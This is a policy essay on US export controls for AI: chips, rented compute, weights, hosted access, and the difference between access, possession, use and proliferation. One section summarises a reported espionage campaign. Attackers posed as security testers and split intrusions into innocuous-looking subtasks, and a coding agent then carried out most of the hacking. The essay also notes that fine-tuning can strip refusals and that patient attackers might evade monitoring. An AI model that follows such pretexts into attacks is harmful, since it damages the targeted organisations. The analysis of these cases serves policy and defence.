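# Export controls on AI: controlling the spread and use of capabilities instead of access

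## How export controls work and what they can reach in AI

Export controls are laws that restrict what people and companies may send, sell or disclose abroad. Governments created them mainly to keep weapons, and goods useful for making them, away from rivals and terrorist groups. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them to the chips used to train and run AI systems, and for eighteen days in 2026 it applied them to two of the systems themselves.

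Export controls on AI can have different aims. A government may want to stop foreigners from using its country's AI at all. It may be much more concerned about foreigners having their own AI, which nobody else can switch off, than about them using its country's AI. Or it may care only about certain uses, such as weapons design. A rule that serves one of these aims can do very little for another, and much depends on exactly what the law can control.

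### Exports and licences

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes three branches of American export law. The Treasury Department runs financial sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department regulates "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products that also have military, terrorist or police applications. Commerce regulates commercial AI under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

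The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* opens by defining an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which includes both shipping a crate and emailing a file. After an item has left the United States, the EAR also cover its "reexport" from one foreign country to another and its "in-country transfer" between holders within the same foreign country.

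Relatively few dual-use exports need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the agency. A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. It typically lists the approved items, the buyer and any middlemen, the countries and the quantities, according to the National Law Review, and it may add conditions such as regular reports.

A licence requirement therefore restricts exports without necessarily banning them, and its effect depends on the agency's review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses applications, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each one. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 from the first policy to the second for sales to China. Sellers still needed a licence,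 but BIS would no longer refuse by default.

### What triggers a licence requirement

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). The destination mostly matters in combination with the item, so there are three triggers for a licence requirement. An industrial pump can illustrate all three.

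The first trigger for a licence requirement is the item itself. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which describes products by their technical characteristics and gives each entry a classification number. If a product fits an entry, its maker checks that number against a chart of countries and may need a licence for some destinations but not others. Goods that match no entry are classed as EAR99, which includes most ordinary consumer products.

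If the pump is an ordinary one that matches nothing on the list, its maker can usually sell it abroad freely, but may need a licence for certain end users. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*, the Entity List names people and organisations that the government reasonably believes are acting against American security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. It also includes some addresses through which sensitive goods reach countries of concern. A listing can cover everything subject to the EAR, in which case even the ordinary pump needs a licence.

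The last trigger is the end use. If the maker knows that the pump will go into a plant producing chemical weapons, it needs a licence whatever the pump and whatever the country. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS may infer that awareness from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts. A seller who notices warning signs has to resolve them, drop the sale or apply for a licence. But end-use controls depend on how much the seller can learn about what the customer is doing, which is much less for a general-purpose product than for a pump.

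A related set of rules requires US persons to get a licence before supporting certain nuclear, missile, chemical, biological or military-intelligence activities abroad, even if no item subject to the EAR is involved. These rules matter for AI because so much of the industry sells services.

### Countries, people and letters

The EAR sort countries into groups, and the one that recurs in AI rules is Country Group D:5. This group, listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules repeatedly refer to "D:5 or Macau".

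Advanced chips need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer itself is located. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as a Chinese customer. This is an end-user control, even though it refers to countries. The requirement dates from November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

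An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If an aerospace firm in Ohio shows controlled engine drawings to an Indian engineer on its staff, it has made a "deemed export" to India. US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover US citizens, US permanent residents or people with protected status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

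"Technology" means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough to release it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* requires the same authorisation for using "access information", such as a password, to cause a release as for exporting the technology. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that machines run and people cannot easily read. Letting a foreign colleague run a finished program is therefore not ordinarily a deemed export, although showing them how it works may be.

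Most licence requirements are in published rules that bind every exporter, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send a single company or university an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for specified items or activities. The letter also sets out how BIS will judge applications, and ignoring it carries the same penalties as breaking any other licence requirement, according to the agency's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024).

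Just Security notes that the government does not publish these letters and that they often precede a public rule. Chip companies received some in 2022, before the general controls that October. Export Compliance Daily (2023) quoted a lawyer who objected that the letters treat companies unequally, since one firm may get a letter while its competitor does not. That seems a fair objection to letters used mainly for their speed.

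### Weights, compute and fine-tuning

A current AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). At one byte per weight, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, small enough to fit on a consumer hard drive.

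Training sets the numbers in a model, called weights, which start as random values. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further on tasks and on examples of good answers. For a leading model, this takes many thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. The cost at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

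Running a model does not change its weights. The computer passes the user's text through them, produces a fragment of an answer, adds it to the text and repeats. A single request takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but all the weights generally have to fit in the chips' working memory. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about twenty H200 chips. Smaller models need far less. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, was running a 27-billion-weight model from the Chinese Qwen family on a laptop in November 2026.

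Fine-tuning is a short round of further training on a finished model, using far fewer examples than the original training. A hospital might use it to teach a model the hospital's style of record-keeping. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights (or a provider that offers it as a service) and usually a tiny share of the original compute. Anyone who holds the weights can also use it to undo behaviour that the developer trained in, including refusing dangerous requests.

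### What there is to control

AI gives an exporting country five things on which it might place a control, and they behave very differently once a customer has them.

| | Is it physical? | Can the customer copy it? | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | No, short of building an advanced chip industry | No, after delivery, though updates and repairs can stop |
| Rented compute | The machines are, but they stay with the supplier | No | Yes |
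| Model weights | No, they are a file | Yes, perfectly and almost for free | No, once someone else has a copy |
| Hosted access | No, it is a service over the internet | No, the weights stay with the provider | Yes |
| Model outputs | No, they are text, code or images | Yes | No |

Chips suit traditional export controls best because they are physical goods, few companies can make the best ones, and the Control List can describe them by performance. Cremean (2025) found that AI controls had focused mainly on hardware and covered software only in narrow niches. The weak point is resale. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that American officials suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

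The same company also shows why rented compute is a separate problem. It supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, so the customers can use the chips while the chips stay in Malaysia. Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored a bill on the subject, told Congress that "physical export controls" do not apply to such remote access. The provider can end the rental, but it cannot take back what the customer has already made. If a customer spends three months training a model on rented machines, it can take the resulting file of weights with it.

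Borders do little to stop model weights from spreading, because a single upload can send them abroad and every later copy is as good as the original. If a developer keeps its weights private, it can guard them, and a licence rule can restrict whom it shares them with. Both measures are less effective once the developer publishes the weights, and the EAR generally exclude publicly available material.

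With hosted access, the customer types a question and receives an answer, and the model never leaves the provider's computers. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing from the point of view of countries without a leading developer, stress that the producing state can withdraw such access "in days, without notice, and without regard to alliances". This power will appeal to a government that wants control, but it alarms that government's allies. Export law developed around items and know-how that pass from one party to another, and it is not obvious which of these a provider hands over when a foreigner uses its chatbot.

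The model's output does pass to the user. A single answer is rarely worth controlling, and the provider cannot recall it. But very large numbers of outputs can be worth controlling, because a developer can use them to train a rival model.

None of the five is very useful alone. Model weights are useless without chips to run them, and training a model on those chips also takes data and skilled people. A country short of chips may rent them, and a country that cannot train a good model may download one. So the value of a control on one item depends heavily on how easily its target can get the same ability through another.

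The main American measures came in this order:

- 7 October 2022: BIS imposed controls on advanced computing chips and on computers containing them, aimed at China, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later revised and extended.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tightened controls on advanced chips and added closed-weight models, with compliance due from 15 May, as JD Supra (2025) reported.
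- 13 May 2025: Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a restriction that it lifted on 30 June, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) recounts.
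- 19 November 2026: A new rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

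## The difference between access, possession, use and proliferation

When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreigners lost the ability to use them. No customer, foreign or American, had ever held a copy, because the models stayed on Anthropic's computers. If Anthropic had published the weights a month earlier, the order would have achieved very little, since anyone who wanted the models could already have downloaded them.

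It matters what the targets of a control have. The usual words for this are access, possession, use and proliferation, but writers on AI policy often use them interchangeably.

### Definitions and tests

An actor (a person, company or government) has *access* to an AI system when it can use the system but someone else holds the system and can end that use. Anyone with a chatbot subscription has access in this sense.

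An actor has *possession* of a model when it holds a copy, or the means to make one, and needs no supplier's consent to run it. A hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own server possesses the model. A laboratory has the means to make a copy if it has enough chips, data and skilled staff to train an equivalent. The "means" part of the definition is less exact, since many actors have some of these means but few have all.

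*Use* is what an actor does with a capability, and at what scale. Drafting one fraudulent email and running ten thousand automated break-in attempts at once are both uses. An actor could do either through access or possession.

*Proliferation* is growth in the number of actors who hold a capability independently of its original supplier. Theft of a model's weights adds to that number, but new subscribers to a hosted model do not. Holders have to be counted separately for each capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. A country that obtains such a model counts as a new holder of only the first capability.

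Four questions sort most cases:

- Can the supplier withdraw the capability? If so, the actor has access, and if not, it has possession.
- Can the holder copy it onward? If so, one holder can become many, which is how possession leads to proliferation.
- Can anyone else observe what the actor uses it for? If nobody can, a rule about use is very hard to enforce.
- How much can the holder run? This sets the scale of use.

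Withdrawal here means that the supplier could stop the actor from using the model at any time, without the actor's cooperation. A licence agreement that forbids military use does not give the supplier that power, because someone who holds the weights can ignore the agreement.

### Structured access and the spectrum of release

Much of this vocabulary comes from a debate about how developers should release their models. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and it does practical work when run on the right computer. A developer who publishes the weights gives away both the information and the tool. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can let people use the tool in the ways it permits while keeping the information.

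Shevlane calls the second arrangement "structured access", and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. For example, OpenAI allowed keyword extraction with its early model GPT-3, banned spam and judged social media posts case by case. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those rules by altering the model or building their own version.

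Shevlane thinks developers can rarely publish some of their know-how and hold back only the dangerous part, because users learn either too little to do anything or enough to do everything. For example, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could produce no text unless they found replacement code online, which let them produce all of it, including the offensive answers.

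Some arrangements fall between access and possession. A developer can deliver an encrypted model that runs only with a key. The customer then has the file, but the developer can withdraw the capability by letting the key expire. This counts as access for as long as the encryption holds. Shevlane expects such encryption to be less secure than hosting the model, and it does not let the developer directly see what the customer is doing.

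*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable and fully open. An API lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, which allows much more than a chat page does. A fully open release includes the training data and other components as well as the weights.

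For export controls, the biggest change between levels comes when users can download the weights. A provider can cut off an API customer as easily as a chat user, but nobody can cut off a person who has downloaded the weights. A fully open release makes it easier for others to build new versions, but the developer has already lost the ability to withdraw access once people have the weights.

Two of Solaiman's cases show how easily a developer can lose control of a model's weights. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days. Other developers have offered downloads only to approved researchers. This slows the spread, but every approved researcher already possesses the model, and the developer cannot fully monitor whether they share it.

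*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses "access" more broadly, to mean the practical ability to use a component, including the money, hardware and skill required. By that definition, a poorly funded university may lack access to weights it has downloaded. In this report's terms, the university possesses the weights but can make little use of them.

### How the four come apart

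Someone using a hosted model ordinarily has access to it without possessing it, and the provider can vary how much access they get. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes a possible future in which different countries receive different versions of the same American system, so foreign users could have plenty of access to AI without possessing any of it.

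Someone with a model's weights but few chips possesses the model without being able to use it much. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, cost about $200,000 or more if the model is compressed and $300,000 at its original precision. At their price of about $32,000 per H200 chip, the twenty or so H200s needed to hold Kimi K3 would cost around $640,000, not including servers and electricity.

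That is enough to run one copy. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports on a far larger deployment, planned by the Chinese owner of TikTok. Even if each of those chips had no more memory than an H200, the cluster could hold about 1,800 copies of Kimi K3. A university with twenty chips and a company with 36,000 could possess the same file, but the company could run more than a thousand times as many copies. Commey's model of release accounts for this difference by separating when an actor obtains the weights from when it can use them effectively.

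A person can also benefit from a model without access or possession. In 2020, DeepMind gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 system's predictions of the shapes of proteins linked to COVID-19, when they could not query the system themselves. Similarly, someone banned by a provider could launch a working cyberattack that a friend obtained from the model with a valid account.

Model outputs can themselves be sensitive. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled weapons data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the test is better evidence of what the law covers than of how dangerous the outputs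 are.

### Hard cases

Several of the cases that matter most for policy involve more than one thing, such as rented chips and the model trained on them. The tests produce clearer results when applied to each separately.

| Case | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the holder copy it onward? | Can anyone observe the use? | How much can the holder run? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model used from an embargoed country | Yes, if the provider can identify the user | Only the outputs | Yes, the provider can | As much as the provider allows | Access |
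| Foreign researcher employed in a US laboratory | Yes for the account, no for what the researcher has learned | Only if the researcher can reach the weights | Yes, the laboratory can | As much as the laboratory allows | Access, sometimes close to possession |
| Chinese firm renting chips in Malaysia | Yes for the chips, no for a finished model that the firm has taken away | Yes for the model | The amount of computing, yes; its purpose, only partly | As much as the contract covers | Access to chips, possession of the model |
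| Downloaded weights | No | Yes | Usually not | As much as its own or rented chips allow | Possession and proliferation |
| Stolen weights | No | Yes | Usually not | As much as its own or rented chips allow | Possession and proliferation |
| Model trained on another model's outputs | Yes for further outputs, no for the new model | Yes | Not the original developer | As much as its own or rented chips allow | Possession of a new model; proliferation if it is comparable |

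The embargoed user is easy to classify under these definitions, but the law is contested. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Others might answer that access amounts to a transfer, because a user who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to argue this but doubts that the argument fits the regulations. It seems clearer to keep access and transfer separate, since very few users try to train a rival model.

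Withdrawal can also be imprecise. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

The foreign researcher is harder to classify. A researcher who only queries an internal model has the same kind of access as a customer, though perhaps to a more capable version with fewer safeguards, while one with permission to handle the weights could copy them. Researchers who change jobs also take know-how that their employer cannot recover, which is part of what is needed to make a frontier model, though far from all of it. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would not cover ordinary users but would restrict foreign staff, including some who might be needed to fix the fault that worried the government. According to Reddie, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from its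 restriction on Mythos 5 two weeks after the June order.

Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that renting out chips gives a government more control than selling them, because the provider can check who the customer is, meter the computing and stop it. They were right about the chips, but this advantage ends once the customer takes a finished model away.

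In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data for building AI models there, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Engineers could carry finished weights home the same way. The amount of computing power also matters. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) judges that the 2,300 advanced chips rented by the Shanghai start-up INF Tech were enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Tan adds that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, though they have the technical ability to do so. The result of the observation test in this case therefore depends on the provider's policy as much as on the technology.

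Downloaded weights are a clearer case of possession. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a host can monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, but a publisher of weights cannot. Meta, for example, published its Llama model, so it could not have switched off the military intelligence tool that Chinese institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army reportedly built on it (Reuters, cited in Cremean).

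Someone who steals a model's weights possesses them and can use them just as someone who downloads them can, even though the law treats the two very differently. Theft and publication differ in how far the model is likely to spread. An intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so the theft may add a single holder, while publication can add anyone with suitable hardware.

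Whether training a model on another model's outputs counts as proliferation depends on how much of the original's ability the new model acquires. If the new model matches the original at programming and little else, only the ability to program has spread.

### Two meanings of diffusion

"Diffusion" is an ambiguous word, because it can mean either that more people are using AI, which governments often encourage, or that more actors hold it independently, which governments often fear.

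In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use "diffusion" to mean adoption. They describe it as slow because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability affects the economy. By contrast, Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls open-weight models "instruments of capability diffusion" for actors shut out of frontier computing, which is close to proliferation as defined here. Gomes regards it as largely good, and proliferation in this sense can be, since it includes a hospital possessing its own model as well as an army possessing one.

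"Proliferation" has a second meaning. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) uses the word for a possible future of smaller, decentralised, open models that people can train without detection.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had two aims. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving compliant countries and companies the best American models and chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule but kept both aims. When BIS (2026) announced its November 2026 controls on remote computing, it also committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes.

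AI adoption and the number of independent holders can change separately. If every school in Kenya subscribed to an American chatbot, adoption would rise sharply, but the number of independent holders would stay the same. A single secret theft of a model would add a holder without noticeably changing adoption.

### The nuclear comparison

"Proliferation" has associations from nuclear policy, where governments have long tried to spread a technology's benefits without spreading its most dangerous form. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may not help others get one. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that civil nuclear material stays in civil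 use. In return, all members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

The treaty is therefore a precedent for restricting who possesses something while encouraging many of its uses. Hosted AI resembles electricity bought from a neighbour's reactor, because the customer gets the benefit without the machinery and the neighbour can cut off the supply. Countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for a right to peaceful use, and a similar AI agreement would be a poor deal for them if the supplier could withdraw access at will. Such an agreement would probably need some assurance of continued access, so suppliers would have to give up part of their power to withdraw it.

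Nuclear safeguards are hard to apply to model weights, which contain no scarce material. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. Inspectors can weigh and count the material, and removing a kilogram leaves the store a kilogram short. A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, and turning one copy into a thousand requires only more storage.

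Nuclear policy also has a usable, if imperfect, line between civil and military material. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about five per cent or less, while weapons generally use about ninety per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so inspectors monitor the centrifuges as well as the fuel. No comparable number separates a civil AI model from a military one. The same model, with the same weights, can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair or for an attacker to exploit.

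Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from the lack of a physical bottleneck that non-proliferation is a poor main defence for AI. They think adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months, and that one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo the whole effort. They would rather spend money and political effort on making hospitals, power grids and other targets harder to damage. This is a strong argument against relying on permanent denial, but a weaker one against controls meant only to delay adversaries. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that some measures could usefully give defenders more time to prepare.

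Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Gomes builds on this by proposing an international body similar to the IAEA, supported by chips that can attest to what they are running. This body could account for hardware roughly as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. It would have much more trouble establishing who holds a particular set of weights, because a copy on an ordinary hard drive gives off no signal until someone runs it.

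## The case for controlling spread and use instead of access

A government that worries about foreigners misusing AI can try to keep the technology away from them altogether. It can also let most of them use AI that someone else hosts, and save its controls for the spread of independent capability and for the most dangerous uses. The case for this narrower approach rests on five premises:

1. The harms that justify controls come from particular users and uses.
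2. A supplier that hosts a model can monitor its users, refuse their requests and withdraw the service.
3. Proliferation is hard to reverse, while a supplier can end access at any time.
4. Denying access is costly, both to the country that does it and to its allies.
5. Governments and companies can police spread and use at a tolerable cost.

Supporters defend different parts of the case. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that policy should focus on where people reach models, such as cloud services, programming interfaces and identity systems. Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) argues that denial has failed even with chips and that American models should stay open to the world. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*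 (2025) defends denying China computing power. The International Center for Law & Economics calls Anthropic the most notable advocate of export controls and compute restrictions.

### Which users and which uses

Very few people who use an American chatbot abroad could do anything with it that would worry a defence ministry, so the first official arguments for the chip controls were about specific uses. Helen Toner, who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that the early messaging was about Chinese military applications and human rights abuses. Observers soon objected that drones carry small chips and that image recognition does not need an enormous data centre. The argument then shifted to China's ability to build very advanced AI, which Toner considers the most sensible version.

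A control is hard to keep focused on uses when the product is general-purpose. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes this harder by drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. CSET examined almost 3,000 Chinese military tenders for AI work, and Toner reports that the suppliers included small new companies, and universities with no traditional link to defence, as well as the giant state-owned firms. An American provider that screened out every known arms maker would still serve some of the military's suppliers.

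This objection is serious, and it limits the argument. If a supplier cannot separate civil from military customers in a country, it may have to treat the whole country as the user, as the chip rules already do for companies headquartered in China. But this does not justify refusing a hospital in Japan or a bank in Brazil. The June 2026 order covered both because it applied to every foreign national.

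### What a host can see

In its best-known test, monitoring detected the misuse, but late. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

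The attackers told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs that looked ordinary on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. In one sequence it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. A handful of the break-ins succeeded.

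Anthropic's safeguards missed the start of this activity, but its persistence triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. By then the group had already stolen data. There was also evidence that it had given other teams lasting access to some networks, which banning accounts could not undo.

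Defenders of hosted access can reply that a downloaded model would have been worse. The attackers would have had no account to lose, no company would have noticed the traffic, and nobody could have warned the victims. That seems right, but one case is weak evidence of how well monitoring works in general. A company can report only the campaigns it catches, and this case comes from Anthropic's own report. A more patient group that spread fewer requests over more accounts might have gone undetected for much longer. Woodward and Rogoyski add that restrictions based on nationality are hard to enforce on individual accounts, so a host's power to refuse someone depends on knowing who they are. Hosting gives the supplier a useful chance to notice misuse, but this falls well short of preventing it.

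### Mistakes that a supplier can undo

A provider can close an account it should not have opened, but a developer cannot recall published weights that turn out to be dangerous. Toner generally favours open models but makes an exception for the most advanced ones, because developers understand them least. She suggests a lag of perhaps six to eighteen months before such models become open, during which the developer can test them thoroughly and still withdraw them or add safeguards.

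The main difficulty is that capabilities may spread whatever anyone does. In January 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation predicted that models of GPT-4's generation would "diffuse by default", and that any attempt to license their release would probably fail. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. Developers may also lose their model weights to theft. When 80,000 Hours asked Toner whether the United States was on track to stop China taking its best models, she answered "No." Her best hope was that China would find open models good enough and not bother to take the best ones.

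Still, it matters how many actors hold a capability and when they get it. Toner thinks better security is worthwhile even if it cannot keep out China, because it may keep out North Korea, a terrorist group or an angry young person with help from an AI system. The difficulty of reversing proliferation is therefore a good reason to be cautious about new capabilities, but not to restrict ones that are already widespread.

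### What denial costs

Denying customers access sends them to other suppliers. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models there in 2026. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers have also made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

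Graylin and Rosenwasser suspect that the chip controls sped this up by forcing Chinese firms to build cheaply and then give the results away. The figures do not establish that. OpenRouter's users are developers who shop around, and as Just Security concedes, downloads do not automatically become products. People would probably have used cheap, capable models with or without chip controls. But the figures show that customers who lose access to an American model have alternatives.

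The exporting country may also lose influence. Toner compares the benefit of supplying the world's AI to that of supplying its films and music, which is hard to define but probably real. She doubts that this benefit depends on exporting the most powerful systems, since foreign governments and companies often want help fitting a model into their existing software more than they want a supercomputer.

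Woodward and Rogoyski are more concerned about allies' security. Attackers can reach capable models through ordinary commercial accounts or open weights, whatever export law requires, while a power company in an allied country obeys the law and loses its model the day the order arrives. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that much defensive work, such as sorting logs and reviewing code, does not need the best model. A weaker substitute would therefore limit the damage, though it would leave defenders behind attackers who still had something better.

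China's record is evidence against the argument, made by some officials and companies, that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology. According to Toner, Chinese leaders were assuming by 2015 at the latest that the United States would cut them off and that they needed their own industry. American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei then confirmed their view. When Washington allowed limited sales of H200 chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying them, as Graylin and Rosenwasser point out, even though the H200 was better than the Chinese chips available. If China intends to build its own industry anyway, selling it chips in the meantime may simply help it.

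That is a good argument against expecting China to stay dependent, but it is much less relevant to other countries. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen. Neither country is likely to train a frontier model from scratch, so each is mostly choosing between foreign suppliers, and American restrictions can affect which one it chooses.

Toner judges an export control by asking what the target will do instead. Refusing to sell a country light bulbs achieves nothing, because it can buy them elsewhere. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so withholding those can set a country back a long way. Hosted models seem as easy to replace as light bulbs for ordinary work, but closer to the chip machines for the few tasks that only the best models can do, at least until somebody publishes a model that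 can do the same.

### Whether anyone can do the policing

The International Center for Law & Economics expects AI security to become more like fraud prevention, which banks do continuously and never finish. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes that governments limit the computing power available for training powerful models, restrict which queries customers may run and at what scale, and verify who reaches frontier systems through the cloud. An adversary might get around any one of these controls, but would need far more effort to get around all three.

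But use abroad is hard to verify. A provider can see a customer's prompts but not necessarily the purpose behind them, and a government sees neither unless the provider reports them. The Bureau of Industry and Security has limited means to check for itself. The Foundation for American Innovation, which wants stricter controls, calls the bureau "notoriously under-resourced". Chatham House accepts that layered controls leave gaps between jurisdictions if each country acts alone.

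A fairly small number of model developers and cloud companies would do most of the checking, and they already have technical control over their services. This is more manageable than sending inspectors abroad, but it is not cheap, and Chatham House does not estimate what its three controls would cost. Customers would also lose privacy. A foreign ministry, for example, may not want a service whose American provider can read its prompts and report them to Washington. The approach also works only when a company hosts the model, so it does not cover weights that people have already downloaded. Of the five premises, this one has the least evidence.

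### The argument for denial

Advocates of denial often worry more about national power than about individual misuse. Even if no Chinese user misused American AI, it would still help a chip designer in Shanghai produce better chips and a state-owned manufacturer cut its costs. Some of these gains would eventually reach the armed forces, which draw on the whole economy. Monitoring would not detect that access was making a rival stronger, because no single request would be objectionable. A government can also count the sales it refuses, even if it cannot verify what happens abroad.

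The Foundation for American Innovation applies this reasoning to computing power. It is concerned more with how much computing China has in total, both to train later models and to run AI throughout its economy, than with whether China can produce one excellent model. It argues that greater efficiency does not remove the American advantage, just as an invention that made cars go ten times further on the same fuel would make oil reserves more valuable. The foundation expects that if Washington lifted the controls, tens of millions of advanced Nvidia chips would flow to China, state-owned companies and the army would hoard them, and China would soon overtake the United States because it faces fewer obstacles to building power supplies and data centres. It quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying that his company's problem was chip bans and never money.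 For the same reason, the foundation wants to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad.

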